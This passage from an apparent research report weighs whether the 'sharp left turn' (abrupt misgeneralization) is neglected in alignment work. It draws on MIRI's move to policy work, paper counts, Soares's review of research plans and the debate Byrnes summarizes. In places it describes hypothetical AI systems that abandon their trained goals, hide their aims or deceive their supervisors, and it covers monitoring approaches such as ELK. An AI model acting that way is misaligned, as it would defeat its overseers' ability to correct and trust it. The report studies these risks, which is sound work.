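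Bourgon gave two main reasons for the latest change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because some of its staff found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. It had also become more hopeful about persuading governments. The public and policymakers had responded better to warnings about extinction than MIRI had predicted, and the heads of several AI companies had signed a statement that treated extinction as a serious risk. Bourgon still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but thought other plans were even less promising.

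MIRI's leaders still worried about the problem Soares had described. Bourgon repeated the complaint that most alignment researchers were working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties" or assuming those difficulties away. If MIRI is right that technical work has too little time to succeed, halting AI development is a response to both the sharp left turn and slower forms of misalignment. Two years later, the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 also put advocacy and policy ahead of technical research, though they didn't necessarily share MIRI's view of the danger.

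Bourgon's post also included a dissent from someone inside MIRI, who supported a short-term effort on policy but thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research. The dissenter thought MIRI could use its experience with agent foundations to help regulators decide what to measure and how. A reader of the post feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical work.

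Later in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that the organization still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had a new team for technical questions about governance. A shortage of money doesn't seem to have forced the change. Bourgon did not give that as a reason, and MIRI had reserves for about two years, according to a summary of *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024).

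Two other institutions that had studied the dangers of very capable AI shut down in 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led, closed in April. In May, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The team had been a major supporter of research on scalable oversight.

McAleese's lists show the effect on agent foundations. The technical list includes MIRI with 10 people and a closing date of 2024, and the non-technical list includes it as an advocacy organization with 5 people. The three remaining agent-foundations groups, Dovetail Research, CORAL and Orthogonal, have 8 people in total.

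## Do these figures show that abrupt misgeneralization is deprioritized?

These figures alone don't show that abrupt misgeneralization is deprioritized. The paper counts suggest that few researchers work directly on it, but they don't show whether researchers think it is unlikely or want more work on it. Soares's July 2022 post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, is better evidence of neglect. It judges research plans one at a time. Several people whose work he discussed replied, and some agreed that they weren't working on the problem he described.

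"Deprioritized" could mean that researchers think a scenario is unlikely, want less new effort spent on it, or do little work on it, and each of these claims needs different data.

| Claim | Data that could support it | Closest data available |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers think it unlikely | Probabilities from researchers who have read a definition of the scenario | Eight DeepMind researchers' ratings of related arguments, and the 69% in 2021 who had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" |
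| Researchers want less new effort on it | Answers about where the next unit of effort should go, with this scenario as an option | A 2026 survey of safety leaders that put sudden and gradual takeover in one category |
| Researchers do little work on it | Papers, staff or grants sorted by scenario | Papers, staff and grants sorted by agenda |

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. In 2022, for example, Soares considered the scenario likely and wanted many more people to work on it. But he had tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed, and by then he returned to it only occasionally.

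### Can paper counts reveal beliefs?

It is tempting to conclude from a small number of papers that researchers doubt the scenario. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Each research agenda serves one scenario.
2. Researchers choose agendas according to how likely they think the scenarios are.
3. Published output is proportional to effort.

If all three were true, an agenda's share of the papers would match the weight that researchers give to its scenario. None of the 17 categories in the count of conference papers is about war, so researchers would have to give no weight to a war that AI makes worse. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2021 gave that scenario a median of at least 10%. A different group wrote the conference papers, and people who study war mostly publish elsewhere. These facts may explain the mismatch, but they are also reasons to distrust the method.

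The weakest premise is that each agenda serves only one scenario. Arb Research links sparse coding (an interpretability technique), reinforcement learning safety, and the use of AI-generated data for alignment to the same three problems: goals that misgeneralize, values that are hard to specify, and systems that fool their supervisors. Each of these problems could lead to a sudden or a gradual takeover. Some researchers choose subjects because they apply broadly. John Wentworth, whose work Soares discusses, wrote that he generally looks for obstacles that many strategies would have to overcome.

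Some people do consider abrupt misgeneralization unlikely. In a comment on Soares's post, Shah wrote that the plans he considers don't engage much with the sharp left turn, mostly because he doesn't expect it to happen. Paul Christiano wrote in his own comment that he instead looks for the hardest difficulties he can state concretely and tries to make progress on those, even if none of them is the whole problem.

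Managers may not have much influence over what researchers work on either. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he rarely gets to assign anyone a task, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If that is accurate, even one company's research need not reflect how its leaders rank the dangers.

A researcher, like the safety leaders who voted on where new effort should go, may have good reason to favor a less likely scenario. Suppose she gives one scenario a 30% chance of happening and another a 10% chance. A grant would remove 0.1% of the first risk or 1% of the second:

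- 30% × 0.1% = 0.03 percentage points
- 10% × 1% = 0.1 percentage points

The grant does more than three times as much good if she spends it on the less likely scenario. The benefit is *p* × *f*, where *p* is the probability of the scenario and *f* is the fraction of the risk that the grant removes. Her choice shows which product she thinks is larger, but not which scenario she thinks is more likely. Because *f* is ten times as high for the second scenario, she would choose it unless she thought the first was at least ten times as likely.

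This may describe some researchers' attitude to the sharp left turn. Soares thinks the problem is only "normally hard" and that too few people have tried to solve it. But he also guesses that, at its recent rate of progress, the theoretical work he favors would take about a century to produce the understanding that alignment requires. Someone who accepted that guess and expected AGI within 20 years could reasonably work on something else.

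He replies that 50 people might find an approach that three to six people would miss. He would start to think the odds were favorable if about 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas he found as promising as Wentworth's. So few people work on the problem that there is too little evidence to rule out a larger group succeeding.

Published output also seems to be a poor measure of effort. At least 500 people work on iterative alignment, but Arb's review lists 18 outputs from them. Some work also stays unpublished for a long time. When Shah listed what DeepMind's alignment teams were doing in 2022, he included mechanistic interpretability, which he described as "unpublished so far", so a count of papers at that point would have missed it.

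### Recoding the conference papers

The share of conference papers that deal with abrupt misgeneralization depends heavily on which categories one counts. The table starts with the narrowest plausible choice and adds categories in each row. The groupings and sums are this report's own calculations from the totals for 2,328 safety papers and do not come from the conference study.

| Categories counted | Papers | Share |
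|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | 27 | 1.2% |
| Also scheming and deception, control, and model organisms | 75 | 3.2% |
| Also scalable oversight and monitoring | 292 | 12.5% |
| Also alignment training | 749 | 32.2% |
| Also interpretability | 1,406 | 60.4% |

The last total is 52 times the first, and there is a case for counting every row as relevant to abrupt misgeneralization. Agent foundations includes theory about directing a system of any ability. Work on scheming studies how systems might hide their aims, which a system that had taken a sharp left turn would have reason to do. Developers would also need some way to supervise and monitor such a system. The results of alignment training would have to last through the jump in ability, and interpretability might reveal whether they had.

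Choosing a row means deciding whether methods developed on today's systems would still work after the jump in capabilities. Soares expects most of them to fail, so he would choose a row near the top. Krakovna was more hopeful about these methods, which is a reason to choose a lower row. The total can't settle their disagreement, because each would have to assume an answer before counting.

Splitting the categories wouldn't remove the problem. Soares would count an interpretability paper only if it aimed to understand minds well enough to redirect them after the turn. If a tenth of the interpretability papers met that standard, his total would rise from 27 to about 93, or 4%. Another reader might think half met it and arrive at 15%.

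### Soares's review of research plans

Soares sorted the plans himself by asking whether each one, if it succeeded by its own standards, would help people direct a system after the sharp left turn. He called the results a look into his thought process, not a full argument.

| His judgment | Number of approaches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve part of the problem | About 3 | Theoretical work by researchers with support from MIRI |
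| Could help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations | 1 or 2 | Natural abstractions, and perhaps very ambitious interpretability |
| Could provide a small safety benefit | About 2 | Concept extrapolation and current interpretability |
| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | 9 or more | Truthful AI, eliciting latent knowledge, separate AI services, political agreements |

One plan in the last group was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objected that nobody knows how to make an AI system keep any goal through the turn. His simpler example was a system meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Developers could train it to make diamond-like things in many settings, but he expects that it would do something else after the turn. Truthfulness would be harder to preserve, because truth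 is a more complicated concept than diamond.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an approach from Christiano's Alignment Research Center. In the version Soares discusses, developers train a second system alongside the first to report what the first knows. If the first starts to consider deceiving people, the second reveals it, and the developers correct the fault through gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps during training.

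Soares gave two reasons why this might fail after the turn. The new abilities might not have come from gradient descent, so further gradient descent might not correct the system quickly enough. The system's concepts might also change too fast for the second system to follow. He compared this to a scientist who scans mammal brains throughout their evolution and learns to decode the visual cortex very well, but finds the same tools of little use once one species starts reasoning about abstract mathematics. If the second system did keep up, it would have gone through a sharp left turn too, and people would need a way to keep that system honest as well.

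Vivek Hebbar had objected in conversation that if developers could accurately judge the consequences of every action, each training step would make the system a little more capable and also teach it a little more about what people want. Soares replied that this assumes all the gains come from training. Much of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks, not their genes. He expects AI systems to gain many abilities in a similar way, without gaining alignment at the same time.

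Soares viewed natural abstractions more favorably. This is Wentworth's idea that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful. If Wentworth is right, people might be able to recognize the concepts inside a very alien mind and choose one for it to pursue. Soares doubted that the idea was correct in the way this would require, but he thought success would solve a big part of the problem.

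He also made an exception for interpretability, which he thought was already getting the effort it deserved. He thought it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, the system's design made it easy to aim the system at a chosen concept, and people understood the system well enough to do so. He was skeptical of all three conditions but still wanted more interpretability work because it could make some other solution more effective.

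By his count, four or five of at least 15 approaches could help with the core problem, and he was "slightly pleasantly surprised" by how many there were. His complaint of neglect is about how many people work on each. He thought the large majority of the field's working hours went to something else, but he gave no figures. McAleese's 2025 staff estimates are consistent with this, since even agent foundations and interpretability together account for only about a fifth of technical staff.

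Soares wrote most of the post as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers. He said he was probably misunderstanding their plans in important ways, and he had checked only a few of the conversations with the researchers themselves. One reader wrote that they would be embarrassed to publish criticism that relied on invented paraphrases instead of quotations. Another defended the approach, saying that checking every section would have taken too long.

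The approaches that Soares rated highest were also the ones most closely connected to MIRI. He says that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, nearly every researcher he knows of whose new work would help with this problem. That may only show that MIRI funds what it considers important, but it means that the grants and the ratings reflect much the same judgment. A second reviewer with no connection to MIRI would have made the tally more convincing.

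His judgment about coordination, at least, looks different now. He said that it had been too late to persuade AI companies to cooperate since late 2015, and that global coordination "can't be done", though he supported attempts to prove him wrong. Eighteen months after he said this, MIRI itself turned toward policy work.

### What the researchers replied

Shah stressed that he left the sharp left turn aside because he thought it unlikely, not because he thought it hopeless. He also said he cared a lot about finding out whether it was likely, but found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky were so sure. In Shah's case, it would be correct to infer from how little he worked on the scenario that he thought it improbable.

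It would be less accurate for Richard Ngo, whom Soares had paired with Shah in one imaginary conversation. Ngo thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that Soares's view was right. He said he was worried for the same reasons and disagreed mainly with Soares's confidence. He had recently written a similar post about why he didn't expect current research directions to solve alignment if it turned out to be hard. Soares had guessed that Ngo and Shah were relying on small, clever ideas that he could already see would fail. Ngo answered that unexpected ideas are, by definition, ones Soares hasn't considered yet.

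Christiano was not yet convinced that the sharp left turn was a common obstacle. He would have found the idea more persuasive if people had examined many plausible approaches, seen each one fail, and then proposed the turn as what the failures had in common. Wentworth objected that this method assumes that stating the problem concretely isn't the hard part. Christiano replied that he wanted people to be able to give examples of the difficulty and explain why it defeats particular approaches, not to define it formally.

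Some replies corrected Soares's descriptions but supported his main claim. Someone involved with ELK wrote that the project isn't meant to solve the sharp left turn, and that it doesn't depend on asking a system whether it is being deceptive, because the system might not know. The person who mainly wrote the truthful AI paper's appendix on alignment said it had never offered a new solution to the hard parts of alignment, but argued that making a very capable system truthful involves much the same hard parts. A count of direct work on the problem should therefore exclude both plans, although Soares had described them as failed attempts.

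Wentworth's correction suggests that Soares somewhat overstated the neglect. Soares had written that nobody was spending much time on natural abstractions, and had imagined Wentworth admitting that he worked mostly on a description of human values. Wentworth had never spent much time on that. He was mainly studying how AI systems and other minds come to represent abstractions, which he called "a much more ambitious version of interpretability work". His time matters to the overall picture because the whole group may have fewer than ten members.

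Stuart Armstrong, who works on concept extrapolation, disagreed about whether his research addressed the problem. His team wants a system to revise its goal whenever its understanding of the world changes, so that alignment improves as capabilities do. In one experiment, the team gave an image classifier labeled pictures of faces, each with a written word that matched the expression, then added unlabeled pictures in which the two could differ, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD". The classifier was supposed to detect that either feature could explain the labels and keep both as possible goals.

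The set-up resembles the CoinRun experiment. Soares took the main idea to be that a system should ask people about ambiguous cases. He thought this was worth doing, but saw little connection with directing a system after a sharp left turn. Armstrong replied that asking people was a minor part of the method. If Armstrong is right about what his team is doing, the work belongs in the count of direct work; otherwise, as Soares's reading implies, it is ordinary work on misgeneralization. The experiment can't be used to settle this, because nothing in it suddenly becomes more capable.

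These replies come from people describing their own work, so they are better evidence than the paper counts that little research in 2022 aimed directly at abrupt misgeneralization. But they are four years old and come only from people who chose to comment. They also don't show that researchers dismiss the scenario, because Shah and Ngo disagreed considerably about how likely it was but did similarly little work on it.

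### Byrnes on autonomous learning

Another commenter thought Soares was making the problem much harder by assuming that AI systems will at some point switch from learning mainly through gradient descent to learning continually as they work. Steven Byrnes (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and treats that kind of learning as the central issue.

His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information, because they generated ideas, selected the good ones and built on them. AI systems can do the same in chess, where the rules decide who wins, and in formal mathematics, where software can check a proof. Humans can also judge whether ideas make sense in fields without such checks, such as philosophy or military strategy.

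Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the arrival of AI systems that can learn in this open-ended way in any field. In January 2025 he thought that publicly available models couldn't yet do so to any significant degree. Such systems would keep discovering options that their developers had never considered. Experiments would still reveal their false beliefs, but there would be no comparable check for a bad goal.

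Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that humans leaped ahead for reasons specific to evolution. In Byrnes's summary, humans pass on far more of what they learn than other animals do, and language models already learn from that shared store of knowledge, so a similar leap in AI is unlikely. Byrnes answers that passing on ideas is only part of the process. He argues that a system that can also tell which ideas are good and keep building on them could go far beyond what people already know.

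Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of how people will train AI, and he replaces it with a story about Ev, a designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, tests them in the Africa of that time, and leaves. When she comes back, she finds ice cream, video games and contraception. The drives still work as she designed them, but they now produce behavior she didn't expect. Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell have argued that the human record isn't so bad, since people still want children and haven't gone extinct. Byrnes thinks we can't say whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional, and that developers should worry about her surprise.

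The optimists' main argument comes from Beren Millidge, who thinks alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI system that learned such preferences could apply them to technologies nobody has invented yet, and could ask people when it was unsure.

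Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people take part in nearly every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, which Ev couldn't do. He accepts that people use today's models this way but doubts that it will last. He also doubts plans for AI systems to do most alignment research. He thinks only a system that had already taken the turn could make that research ten times as productive, so developers can't count on its help to prepare for it. He leans toward pessimism but considers several of these questions open.

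Byrnes's version of the sharp left turn doesn't have to be sudden. He expects it to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and suspects that people will waste the time. A commenter who pictured the turn as "something getting out of control overnight" argued that progress would probably be gradual enough for developers to learn from each generation of models. Byrnes first took this for a claim that the turn would never happen. After several long replies, the commenter concluded that they didn't disagree much, but a questionnaire might have recorded them as opposed.

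The debate shows that the scenario has received sustained attention, at least in writing. Byrnes responds mainly to seven posts from 2022 to 2024, none of which would appear in a count of conference papers. But most of this writing is about whether the turn will happen, and Soares had already complained in 2022 that he kept hearing arguments that the problem didn't exist instead of proposed solutions. Byrnes does suggest some approaches, such as giving AI systems humanlike social and moral drives and then trusting them to work out what is good, much as people entrust the future to their children. He doesn't think current training methods would produce such systems by default.
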